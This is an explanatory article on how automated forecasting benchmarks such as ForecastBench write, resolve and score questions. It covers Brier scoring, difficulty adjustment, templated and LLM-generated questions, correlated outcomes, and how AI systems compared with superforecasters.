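# Question writing, resolution and market-price copying in automated forecasting benchmarks

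## What is an automated forecasting benchmark, and how does it score a forecast?

A forecasting benchmark is a standard test of how accurately people or AI systems predict events. Each question describes something that may happen by a certain date, such as a rise in an interest rate or a politician's resignation, and the forecaster answers with a probability. After that date, a formula compares the probability with what happened. Researchers have built such tests for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, since the early 2020s. Some are automated, meaning that software produces the questions, collects the forecasts, decides whether the answer to each question is Yes or No (its *resolution*) and calculates the scores.

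ForecastBench is among the best documented automated forecasting benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people and machines predict, launched it in 2024 and publishes its questions, the accompanying market prices and its scoring code.

### Why the questions are about the future

Most tests of language models have fixed answers, which can end up in a model's training data. It is then hard to tell whether a model worked out an answer or had already read it. Early forecasting tests tried to avoid this problem by using questions that had already resolved, but after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, give the example of a question on whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023. It resolved on 1 January 2024, so it is a fair question for a model whose training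 text stops before the end of 2023.

Such questions become useless for testing newer models once developers train those models on newer text. This had already happened to one well-known set of questions from June 2023 to January 2024 when ForecastBench appeared. Karger and colleagues add that the cutoff is only an estimate, usually based on the dates of the text used in the main phase of training, and later phases may add more recent facts. Developers also have a financial interest in high scores, and subtle tuning towards a test with public answers is hard to detect.

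A *future-resolving question* avoids these problems because nobody knows the answer at the time of the forecast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and republishes ForecastBench's results, therefore rates the risk of training contamination as zero.

This protection requires evaluators to wait for the events and to keep supplying new questions, because each set is good for only one date. FRI now releases 500 questions every two weeks. Writing and judging that many by hand would be slow and expensive, which is the practical reason to automate.

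### One round, from question bank to leaderboard

Every night ForecastBench's software updates a question bank, which held 6,435 questions when Karger and colleagues described it. They come in two types.

*Market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where the public bets or votes on whether something will happen. FRI uses Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Each market question has a *market price*, meaning the crowd's probability, whether the crowd trades real money, trades play money or only pools its forecasts. The software makes *dataset questions* by filling a fixed template with values from a regularly updated data series. The sources are ACLED (a database of armed conflict and protest), DBnomics and FRED (collections of mostly economic statistics), Wikipedia and Yahoo! Finance.

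For each round, the software draws 250 questions of each type. Karger and colleagues take an equal number from each source and then spread the draw across topics. ACLED supplied 3,220 of the 6,435 questions in 2024, so with a simple random draw about half the test would have been about events such as riots and battles. The original sets had 1,000 questions, and half of these were pairs of ordinary questions that required a separate forecast for every combination of outcomes. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes the 500-question version in its account of the relaunch.

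*Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, sets out the timetable relative to day D, when forecasts are due. On day D − 10 the software draws the sample of questions and records a *freeze value* for each, which is the current market price or the latest figure in the data series. FRI left the ten-day gap so that it could survey human forecasters on some of the same questions. AI teams first see the questions at midnight UTC at the start of day D and must submit by 23:59:59 that night, which gives them less time to game the test. The freeze values are about ten days old by then, so the *due-date price*, the market price on day D, can reflect news that came out after the freeze.

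Two questions from the first round, which had a freeze date of 12 July 2024 and a due date of 21 July, show what a forecaster gets. The first, from Metaculus, was whether a politician would claim to have lost a major election in a G20 country because of a deepfake. Its *resolution criteria*, the written rules for what counts as Yes, required an election with more than 3 million votes and a claim by 31 December 2024. The freeze value was 29%. The second, from DBnomics, was whether the average temperature at the weather station in Abbeville, northern France, would be higher on the resolution date than on the due date. The freeze value was 17.95 °C, the reading for 12 July, so a forecaster had to guess the temperature on both the due date and the resolution date.

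Forecasters give one forecast on a market question, for its final outcome, and up to eight on a dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. The last resolution date for Abbeville is 19 July 2034.

After the due date, the software checks every night for new outcomes. Dataset questions resolve to the latest published figure, which the publisher may later revise. Market questions resolve when the platform resolves them. Until then, Karger and colleagues score the forecast provisionally against the previous day's crowd forecast, reasoning that crowd forecasts tend to become more accurate as the deadline approaches.

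A new system is first ranked on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, once it has at least 225 resolved dataset questions. This typically takes about ten days, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) in July 2026. The system joins the main leaderboard after 50 days, because FRI found that it needs roughly that long to estimate performance reliably. The main leaderboard averages the dataset score and the market score with equal weight, regardless of how many questions each covers. By August 2026, the main human group had 57 resolved market questions, which count for as much as its 521 dataset results, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of FRI's public files.

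### The Brier score

The score for a single forecast is the *Brier score*, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability of Yes and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A benchmark reports the average over many questions, and lower is better.

| Forecast | Score if Yes | Score if No |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Moving from 0.7 to 0.9 saves 0.08 if the event happens and costs 0.32 if it doesn't. Squaring is what makes the penalty so uneven, and it is also why honesty pays. Suppose that the true probability of Yes is p. The expected score of a forecast f is then

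p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on the forecast. The forecaster controls only (f − p)², which is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise, so the best strategy is to report the true probability. If p is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21. A forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5.

Statisticians call a rule with this property *strictly proper*, and not every natural-looking rule has it. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, contrast the Brier score with linear scoring, in which a forecaster earns the probability it gave to whatever happened. With p at 0.7, an honest forecaster earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. One who always answers 100% earns 0.7. Under that rule the way to win is to exaggerate, and a benchmark that used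 it would train its entrants to do so. (Since March 2026 FRI's leaderboard has displayed its Brier scores on a 0–100 scale, the *Brier Index*, where higher is better and always answering 50% earns 50.)

All of this holds on average. On a single question with p at 0.7, a forecaster who exaggerates and answers 0.9 beats the honest one 70% of the time. Over ten independent questions of this kind, the exaggerator still gets the better total about 15% of the time and ties another 23%. Over a hundred questions, the chance of a better total falls to about 1%. A single outcome is therefore very weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. If someone gave an event a 10% chance and it happened, that doesn't prove the forecast was bad, since one in ten such events should happen. Real questions also overlap, and ten about the same war or stock index carry less information than ten unrelated ones. This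 is partly why FRI spreads its questions over many topics.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The leftover term p(1 − p) is the lowest expected score that even a perfect forecaster can achieve. It is 0.21 for an event with a true probability of 70% and 0.0475 for one at 95%, so a forecaster who happens to get a batch of nearly settled questions will look more skilled than they are.

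This does no harm as long as everyone answers the same questions, but on ForecastBench they don't. The superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments who serve as the expert human standard, have answered only questions from 2024, when FRI recruited 39 of them for a single round in July. A model released in 2026 never answered those questions.

With the relaunch of October 2025, FRI began estimating how hard each question was and subtracting that from the score. This reduces both the penalty for a poor score on a hard question and the credit for a good score on an easy one. For dataset questions, the estimate comes from forecasters who answered several rounds. Suppose forecaster A averages 0.10 on the January questions and forecaster B averages 0.16 on the June questions, so that A looks better. Forecaster C answered both sets, averaging 0.12 in January and 0.20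 in June. If C was equally skilled in both months, the June questions were harder by 0.08. B's 0.16 would then have been about 0.08 in January, which beats A's 0.10. Bastani and colleagues use a two-way fixed effects model to make this adjustment for all forecasters and questions at once. The model treats every score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question, and is fitted by finding the numbers that best match the scores.

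As a shortcut, the main board uses the Brier score of the market price as the difficulty of each market question.

The weak point in the example is the assumption about C. A language model's knowledge stops at its cutoff, so a model that was well informed in January may be out of date by the following winter, and its worse scores would make the later questions look harder than they were. Dominus reports that FRI leaves models out of the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their cutoff, presumably for this reason. Still, adjusting for difficulty seems far better than not adjusting. In FRI's own simulations, which Dominus also cites, the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, against 0.64 for the plain Brier score.

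But simulations can't show how reliable the chain of comparisons remains over two years. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, answered none of the questions the superforecasters did, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that its position relative to them is extrapolated entirely through models in between. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) judged that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters, but warned in the same post that the comparison grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, had raised the same objection in April in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. FRI plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

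### The baseline and tournament boards

Since the relaunch, FRI has also kept two main leaderboards, one measuring how good the model is and the other measuring how good a forecaster anyone can build.

The *baseline board* is for unmodified models. FRI prompts them itself, asking either for a probability alone or for reasoning first, and gives them no tools or market prices. For dataset questions, it does provide the freeze value, since asking whether a number will rise makes little sense without a starting value.

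The *tournament board* allows any method, including web search, extra training and combining several models. Its entrants see the freeze value on market questions too. Cassi AI's system, which led the board in July 2026, breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning to produce a final probability.

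The boards also differ in how they adjust market questions for difficulty. Dominus found in the scoring code that the tournament board uses the due-date price, while the baseline board uses the fixed effects model. FRI told Dominus that tournament entrants have the tools to keep up with events until the due date, which makes that day's price a fair standard for them, while baseline models lack those tools. Market scores on the two boards are therefore not directly comparable.

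FRI told Dominus in August 2026 that it planned to retire the baseline board. The board's files were still changing daily between 7 and 11 August, and FRI appears to have announced nothing since.

Using questions that resolve in the future keeps the answers out of the training data, but three other weaknesses remain. First, software has to generate hundreds of questions a round, and a template or a language model can easily produce ones that are trivial, ambiguous or almost certain to resolve No. Second, a question can be resolved wrongly when its criteria don't fit what happened, or when its source changes or disappears, and a wrong resolution lowers the score of a forecaster who was right. Third, a system that sees a market price can do well by submitting it unchanged, and its score then measures the skill of the crowd that set the price.

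## How are questions made from data series, and what do they test?

ForecastBench's dataset questions are made from templates, which are sentences with gaps for a place, a data series or a date. Karger and colleagues give the example of whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over this month's figure by the resolution date. Replacing Niger with Chad, or protests with riots, produces another question with almost no extra work. Five data sources supplied 4,375 questions in this way for the first question bank.

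Templates also make most outcomes easy to decide, since the software only has to compare two published numbers. Problems arise when a publisher revises, changes or discontinues its series. ForecastBench has fixed rules for some of these cases, such as using a company's last closing price if it leaves the stock exchange. A person has to decide other cases. On Good Judgment's public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open, the question *Between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, how many total fatalities* depended on ACLED's count of deaths in the Pakistani province of Balochistan. When ACLED changed the data it offers, the site's staff switched to weekly totals, which included a few days outside the original dates. They called this an imperfect but reasonable workaround.

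A template question can be easy to resolve but reveal little about the forecaster's skill. For most of ForecastBench's sources, a simple rule gives good forecasts.

### Records and ratings

In the round of 28 September 2025, one of the Wikipedia questions was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later. The question was made from a template with gaps for the athlete, the event and the date. The natural rule for forecasting the answer is *persistence*, assuming that things will stay as they are.

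If this record changes hands once every four years on average, at random times, the chance that McIntosh still holds it after t years is e^(−t/4), which is 98% after a month and 8% after ten years. A forecaster can work that out without knowing anything about swimming. A forecaster who checks the calendar and finds no major championship that month could forecast more than 98%, but if the record stands, this improves the Brier score by at most 0.0004.

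Another Wikipedia question, from July 2024, was whether the chess player Sarasadat Khademalsharieh would have an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) at least 1% higher than on the due date. Her last recorded rating was 2,489, so she needed about 25 more points. The International Chess Federation updates its ratings monthly. The first resolution date was 28 July, a week after the due date and before the August list, so the answer for that date was almost certainly No, however well she played.

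### Share prices and economic series

Questions made from Yahoo! Finance data follow a template and ask whether a company's closing share price will be higher on the resolution date than on the due date. The companies include Ross Stores, an American discount retailer.

Over a week, a share is about as likely to rise as to fall. Over longer periods, the growth of the stock market makes a rise more likely. Suppose a share's logarithmic return is normally distributed, with a mean of 6% a year and a standard deviation of 30%. The chance of a higher price after t years is then Φ(0.2√t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 51% after a week, 58% after a year and 74% after ten years.

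When the true probability is 51%, even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.2499, almost the same as the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A forecaster who moves between 35% and 65% because of company news that investors have already taken into account scores about 0.02 worse per question. The short-term share questions therefore mostly test whether a forecaster avoids seeing patterns that aren't there.

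One FRED question from September 2025 was whether the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's estimate of 30-year expected inflation would be higher a year later. Here the simple rule is to use the share of past one-year periods in which the series rose. That share will be near 50% for a series that wanders up and down and near 100% for one with a strong upward trend, such as a consumer price index. The publication schedule can also matter, because a series updated only once a month may not change within a week, and an unchanged figure doesn't count as an increase.

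### Weather and conflict

DBnomics supplied only 52 questions in 2024, and Karger and colleagues filed all of them under environment and energy. Their example template produced the Abbeville temperature question, which had a due date of 21 July 2024 and several resolution dates. For the resolution date of 17 January 2025, knowing the season is enough, because January in northern France is almost always colder than July. For 21 July 2025, the question compares two July days, so the chance is near 50% unless 21 July 2024 was unusually warm or cool. An ordinary weather forecast would be of much help only for the first resolution date, a week ahead.

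The ACLED questions are harder. One from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30-day period over the preceding 360 days. The question template has blanks for the country and the type of event.

"More than average" sounds like a coin flip, but conflict often comes in bursts. Take an invented country with these numbers of riots in twelve successive 30-day periods:

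2, 1, 3, 0, 2, 1, 2, 14, 3, 1, 2, 5

The average is 3, and two of the twelve periods exceed it, so the historical frequency is 17%. If the future resembles the past, a forecaster who answers 17% has an expected Brier score of 0.14, against 0.25 for one who answers 50%. Someone who follows the country's politics may improve on that, since the count can't show that an election is due.

Karger and colleagues' results suggest that information about current events added little overall, at least for the models of 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.138 on dataset questions without news articles and 0.142 with them. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.161 without articles and 0.162 with them. The system for finding articles may have been poor, or most of the useful information may have been in the series itself.

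### The missing baseline

It would help to know how well the simple rules do by themselves. Karger and colleagues tested seven baselines, but all of them were language models or combinations of language models. These are some of their scores on dataset questions, for resolution dates up to 180 days ahead:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 0.118 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the top-ranked model overall | 0.138 |
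| General public (median forecast) | 0.153 |
| GPT-4 | 0.167 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Persistence or historical frequency | not reported |

FRI's public files contain some reference and dummy entries, which Dominus leaves out of the analysis of market scores. Neither Dominus nor FRI's July post gives a dataset score for these entries.

To see why the last row matters, suppose that half the questions are coin flips and the other half are about events with a 2% chance. A forecaster who can tell the two groups apart, and answers 50% or 2% accordingly, has an expected score of 0.135, which would have beaten the public and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The real mix of questions is surely different, so this example can't be used to estimate how a real statistical rule would have done. But it shows that a score well below 0.25 isn't, by itself, evidence of much forecasting skill.

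Good Judgment also writes that nobody would have hired superforecasters to predict a city's temperatures next month, because meteorological models do that. It adds that an AI system outperforming those models would be newsworthy. The same applies to the other sources, and FRI could run a standard time-series method on every dataset question for far less than it costs to recruit people.

### Fifty share prices, one stock market

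The 250 dataset questions are split equally among five sources, so a round has about 50 questions on share prices, all with the same start date and resolution dates. A good week for the stock market turns many of the answers to Yes at once, whatever happens at the individual companies. Likewise, a warm spell can affect most of the weather stations in France.

Suppose one forecaster answers 60% on all 50 share questions and another answers 40%. If 35 of the shares rise, the first scores 0.22 and the second 0.30. If 35 fall, the scores are reversed. Each forecaster has made a single guess about the market, without showing any knowledge of the 50 companies. Share questions make up a fifth of the dataset questions, so the 0.08 gap changes the overall dataset score by 0.016, most of the 0.020 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the superforecasters in 2024.

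The usual way to express this is the *effective sample size*, the number of independent questions that would give an equally precise average. If n scores have the same variance σ² and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

For independent scores it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

effective sample size = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 250 questions and an average correlation ρ of 0.02, the effective size is 250/5.98, or about 42. The margin of error is then 2.4 times as wide as it would be for 250 independent questions. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because 500 questions have an effective size of 46 and the upper limit is 1/ρ, or 50.

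The 0.02 is an illustrative figure, calculated by assuming a correlation of 0.10 between questions from the same source and none between questions from different sources, which doesn't seem extreme. Karger and colleagues treated every question as independent in their statistical tests. They acknowledged that this could overstate their confidence in the differences between models, but they expected the variety of topics and sources to keep the effect small and hoped to study it later.

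When comparing two forecasters on the same questions, what matters is how the differences in their scores correlate across questions. A surprise that hurts both equally cancels out, but the one in the share example does not because the forecasters leaned in opposite directions.

The first version of ForecastBench tested directly whether forecasters understood such connections. One of its combination questions paired two French weather stations. If each station has a 50% chance of being warmer on the resolution date, the chance that both are warmer is 25% when the outcomes are independent and 40% when their correlation is 0.6. Karger and colleagues found that the models did badly on combination questions. On a set that included combination questions from both halves of the benchmark, the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.130. The superforecasters did better, scoring 0.076, even though they hadn't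 answered the combinations and the researchers had multiplied their separate forecasts as if the events were independent.

Results also overlap when the same question is scored on several resolution dates. If a share price rises sharply in the first week, for example, it will probably still be higher after a month. The superforecasters' question set had 200 questions, of which 90 were market questions according to Dominus, so their 521 dataset results must come from at most 110 dataset questions, most of them scored on several dates.

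The overlap is greatest on the preliminary leaderboard. A new system usually joins it about ten days after submitting. By then, only the forecasts for the first resolution date, seven days ahead, can have resolved, so the system's first ranking may depend on what happened in a single week.

### AI systems catch up with the superforecasters

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' Brier scores on dataset questions were improving by 0.020 a year. They projected that the models would catch up with the superforecasters in June 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from November 2025 to April 2027. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems matched the superforecasters on these questions in May 2026, about a month earlier than projected.

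When FRI made its announcement in July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. Until shortly before then, only green-tree, an entry from Google DeepMind, had ranked above them. Torchcast held the top three places. It told FRI that it uses several AI agents to analyse each question and gather evidence, and that it combines models it has trained with commercial ones.

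Good Judgment noted that four Google DeepMind entries were above the superforecasters in March, but three had dropped below them by 13 April as more questions resolved. It called the March result noise in a small sample. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, an article on a survey that FRI ran, also reports one respondent's worry that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

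Luck could well explain one entry's result, but it is a much weaker explanation for 17 unless many of them had the same lucky week. Some of the 17 come from the same team, and systems that enter the same round answer the same questions, so they shouldn't count as 17 separate successes. FRI says its analysis of ranking stability suggests these early results will hold up, and it expects many of the systems to stay above the superforecasters on dataset questions. It also warns that, across its July results as a whole, many confidence intervals overlap substantially and the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead.

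A more recent blog post, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, draws on conversations with FRI staff and is less cautious. It treats AI systems as equal to or better than the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, citing ForecastBench as one example, and puts general-purpose models about six months behind specialised systems. The open problem, on this view, is how quickly the advantage fades on other kinds of question. About a year earlier, FRI had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

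### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, mainly objects that dataset questions suit machines because they have long histories, clear base rates and quick feedback. It says the real news would be if language models did poorly on them. FRI largely agrees, writing that language models may have an advantage over people on questions that involve looking up a lot of data and establishing base rates. The two organisations disagree mainly about how much it matters that language models do well on these questions.

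Another objection is that the templates are no longer new. The superforecasters first saw them in 2024, whereas AI developers now know the wording and sources and can "teach to the test". FRI makes this easy by publishing its data. Bastani and colleagues tell entrants that FRI will start resolving their forecasts after 14 days and make the results available for download, and Karger and colleagues offered the data as training material from the start. A team could use the archive to calculate how often each template had resolved Yes for each country, company or time horizon.

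A competent statistician would train a system this way, and doing so wouldn't be cheating or reveal the answer to any future question. But a system that has learned how often ACLED questions resolve Yes has learned something about ForecastBench that it can't use on a question with different wording and no archive. Good Judgment shows that developers have the opportunity and the incentive to train this way, but it gives no evidence that any of them has done so, or of how much it would help. Giving the same systems questions based on unfamiliar series would be a fairly direct test.

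### Market questions that a database can answer

The complaint about data-heavy questions also applies to some of the market questions that make up the other half of ForecastBench. *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to the July announcement, cites two that FRI had used as examples: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment calls such cases "dataset questions in market clothing" because sports databases and climate records can settle them.

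Another example is a market question in ForecastBench's September 2025 round on whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by the end of the month. It came from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has also run a yes/no question that depended on ACLED's count of deaths in Israel and Palestine. The page for that question gave the previous year's figure, 139, as a starting point. The question closed in 2023, before ForecastBench existed, but it would have counted as a dataset question if ForecastBench's software had produced it from a template.

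Good Judgment has also asked questions of this kind on its own site, Good Judgment Open. *Will the yield for US 10-year Treasury securities be higher* (2025) compared the yield on 3 April with the yield on 1 April, using figures from FRED. The question has almost the same form as a ForecastBench template, but forecasters had to predict how investors would react to the new tariffs Donald Trump was expected to announce on 2 April. The crowd put the chance of a higher yield at 28%, well below 50%, and the answer was No.

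A database can settle a question without containing enough information to predict the answer. The Treasury question was interesting because someone had chosen those two days for a reason, whereas a template applies the same wording in every round, whether or not anything is about to happen. Separating questions chosen for a reason from templated ones is better than separating dataset questions from market questions, but it is harder to automate because a person or program has to notice that the tariff announcement is coming.

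FRI plans to update its dataset questions in autumn 2026, but doesn't appear to have released the new ones yet. New templates would make the comparison between people and AI systems fairer, at least until FRI publishes enough outcomes to train on. FRI also plans to add quantile questions, in which a forecaster gives a value instead of a probability, such as the weekly rise in Apple's share price that has only a 5% chance of being exceeded. These should make better use of the share data, because the typical size of a weekly change is much easier to predict than its direction. But a list of Apple's past weekly changes would give a fairly good answer, so the new questions will need a simple statistical baseline as well.

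## How do language models write forecasting questions, and which flaws get through?

A language model can use the news to write questions about specific upcoming events, which a fixed template can't do. FutureSearch, a company that develops AI research agents, has built a system that does this without human writers. In the autumn of 2025, it produced 1,499 yes/no questions, all due to resolve between 15 October and 31 December (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*). One was whether Bulgaria would have at least eight new F-16 fighter jets by the end of the year, and another was whether Coco Gauff would become player of the year on the women's tennis tour.

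### From a news article to a full question

The system starts with a *seed*, a piece of text that suggests a subject. Of the 2,500 seeds Bosse and colleagues used, 2,000 were articles from GDELT and Media Cloud, two services that collect news from around the world, and 500 were revenue forecasts for the companies in the S&P 500 share index. Without seeds, the models tended to repeat themselves or choose topics too broad for a precise question.

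For each seed, an agent (a language model that can search the web and read pages over several steps) proposed up to seven draft questions, for a total of 14,073. Web research was essential at this stage. In earlier experiments without it, models produced a question about whether a space mission would take place by the end of 2025 when the launch had already moved to 2026. They also named nonexistent sources for the answer. The models were probably relying on a launch date from before their knowledge cutoff and guessing what an agency would publish.

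Another agent then turned each draft into a full question with background and resolution criteria. The researchers instructed it to define even seemingly simple events, such as a meeting between Putin and Zelensky. For a question about whether China and Taiwan will go to war, it could instead ask about something easier to define, such as whether one side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. This makes the question clearer but changes its meaning, since a naval blockade without missiles would count as No.

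The agent must also choose a source that will certainly exist on the resolution date. For the death of the Dalai Lama, "credible reporting" is enough because every major newspaper would cover it. It is risky to ask whether global investment in AI will exceed $150 billion "according to a report by Gartner, McKinsey or similar", because those firms may not publish that figure in time.

### Four checks

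Separate agents then assessed each question for one type of flaw. The examples below come from the researchers' instructions to these agents.

| Check | Flaw | Example | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Research and judgement barely improve the forecast | A coin toss | "Great" on a four-point scale |
| Ambiguity | Reasonable people could disagree about the outcome | Whether a newspaper article amounts to an endorsement | "Great" on a four-point scale |
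| Resolvability | An AI agent may be unable to find the answer | A one-off report that may never appear again | "Very certainly yes", meaning a chance above 95% |
| Triviality | The answer is almost certain | A forecast below 2% or above 98% | Never applied |

To check resolvability, an agent had to open the source and report its current value, which should expose an invented web page. To check triviality, an agent made its own forecast. Bosse and colleagues had planned to drop questions with extreme forecasts but kept them because there were so few.

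Finally, the software grouped questions with similar wording, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, looked for duplicates within each group. About one in nine drafts remained at the end.

### What the experts rejected

The system depends on the idea that judging a question is easier than writing a good one. Bosse and colleagues hired outside expert forecasters to review 149 questions it produced. The experts accepted 75.2%, called 16.8% trivial or uninteresting, and called 8.1% ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The paper reports 122 accepted questions, but 75.2% of 149 is 112, so 122 is probably a misprint.

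These questions had already received the top rating for both quality and ambiguity, but the experts rejected a quarter of them. If the sample was representative, the full set contains about 250 trivial or uninteresting questions and 120 flawed ones. The estimate of 120 is rough, because 12 flawed questions out of 149 are compatible with a true rate from 5% to 14%. A flawed question can also be harmless if its answer turns out not to depend on the unclear part of its wording. That may be why a person who resolved a separate sample of 100 questions found only three that had to be annulled.

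Some of the published examples seem to break the researchers' own rules. In their instructions, the researchers warn against asking whether there will be a magnitude-7 earthquake, because a forecaster can't do much better than using the historical frequency. But the final set includes a question on whether at least three X-class solar flares, the most powerful kind, would occur within eleven weeks. The researchers also discourage questions about financial prices, but the final set includes one on whether Spain's ten-year government bond yield would be below France's on 31 December.

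The duplicate check removes reworded versions of the same question, but not different questions that depend on the same event. One question was whether Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket would make a second flight, and another was whether New Glenn would launch NASA's ESCAPADE mission. ESCAPADE was on the second flight, so a single launch settled both. At least four questions concerned the strength of the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season.

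Bosse and colleagues tested how varied their questions were by having OpenAI's GPT-5.2 compare 15 random pairs from each of 12 topics. It rated 70% of the 180 pairs as completely different and found no duplicates. This is good evidence that the set isn't full of near-copies, but the sample could easily miss a few, since the largest topic alone has 337 questions, or 56,616 possible pairs.

### Questions on complex topics

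Good Judgment is more sceptical about AI question writers. Ryan Adler, who leads its question team, has written that the best models still struggle to produce clear, resolvable questions on complex topics. In the company's trials, models relied on data that didn't exist, wrote ambiguous criteria and missed the political context that makes a question useful to a decision-maker. Good Judgment doesn't say how often these flaws occurred or name the models.

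FutureSearch's web research and checks are meant to prevent missing data and ambiguous criteria, and the expert review suggests that they do so most of the time. Political context is harder to check, and none of the agents rated it directly. Bosse and colleagues list relevance to decisions as a secondary goal.

One of their questions asks whether the EU will publish, by 31 December, a regulation on scrapped vehicles that sets a minimum recycled-plastic content for new vehicles. The wording is precise, but a carmaker would probably care more about the size of the minimum than about whether the regulation is published by then.

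### Stronger models scored better

If a question set measures forecasting skill, better models should get better scores, and Bosse and colleagues found that they did. GPT-5 beat the smaller GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the newest model, Gemini 3 Pro, came first. To check whether luck could explain this order, the researchers randomly resampled the questions 10,000 times, allowing repeats. Gemini 3 Pro came first every time, and GPT-5 came second in 99.1% of the samples.

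More effort also seemed to help. For 500 of the questions, the researchers had GPT-5 research and forecast three to five related subquestions, then gave the results to Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts improved in 94.4% of the random redraws. GPT-5 worked on the subquestions two days after the main research, so a little of the improvement may have come from newer information.

These results show that the set isn't mostly noise, but individual questions could still be flawed. If 17% of the questions were so trivial that every model scored zero on them, the gaps between models would shrink by 17%, but the ranking would stay the same. An ambiguous question could even favour a stronger model, which may be better at guessing how the resolver will read it. The comparison also included no human forecasters, so it doesn't show how the models would compare with people on these questions.

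The winning entry, Gemini 3 Pro, also has a timing problem, because Google released it late in 2025, after some of the events had taken place. The researchers gave it the material that GPT-5 had collected in October and a prompt with the October date. The test was therefore fair only under an assumption about when Gemini 3 Pro's training text ended, and future-resolving questions are supposed to avoid that kind of assumption.

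A benchmark of this kind never runs out of new questions, but it could still come close to saturation, which FutureSearch claims on its website is impossible. If several systems came close to the true probabilities, their scores would bunch together near the limit set by chance, and separating them would take a very large number of questions.

### Questions written after the event

FutureSearch had to wait until January 2026 to resolve its questions. A faster method is to give a model a news report, have it write a question that someone might have asked before the event, and take the answer from the report. Such *back-generated questions* work only for models whose knowledge cutoff is before the event, but researchers can produce thousands of them without waiting.

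News reports are mostly about things that happened, so questions written from them can be ones that nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, examined a set that other researchers had made from daily news. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the set is similarly over-specific, though they acknowledge that this is a subjective judgement.

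A sensible forecaster might give the Detroit event a one-in-a-thousand chance and get a Brier score of 0.998, almost the worst possible. Someone who knew that the question came from a news report could answer 99% and score 0.0001. Knowing how the set was made therefore leads to a better score on this question than estimating the probability well.

Question sets generated from news also leave out reasonable questions. If a company closes early in 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, so a model working from news reports is unlikely to generate a question about its third-quarter revenue that year, which would be zero. In 2024, that would have been a good question.

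To test how often the answers could be guessed from the questions' wording alone, Paleka and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021. They trained it on the earlier questions in the set and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news. It got over 80% of the yes/no questions right. The researchers had balanced the Yes and No answers, so it couldn't have done this by always giving the same answer. On questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%, it reached as much as 80%. A new version of the four-option questions, made with a newer model and better instructions, reduced this to 55%.

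Some patterns are legitimate, because certain types of event are more common than others. But DeBERTa scored only 55% on Metaculus questions and 59% on Manifold questions, where guessing would score 50%. Most of its success on the questions made from news therefore probably came from clues the question writer left.

### Adding questions with the opposite answer

A partial remedy is to have a model change some details, such as the street or city, so that the new question looks similar but usually resolves No. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, call this *reference class spanning*. They used it when compiling 2,621 questions for July and August 2024 and checked each outcome with an AI search service. In their tests, fewer than 5% of the recorded outcomes were wrong.

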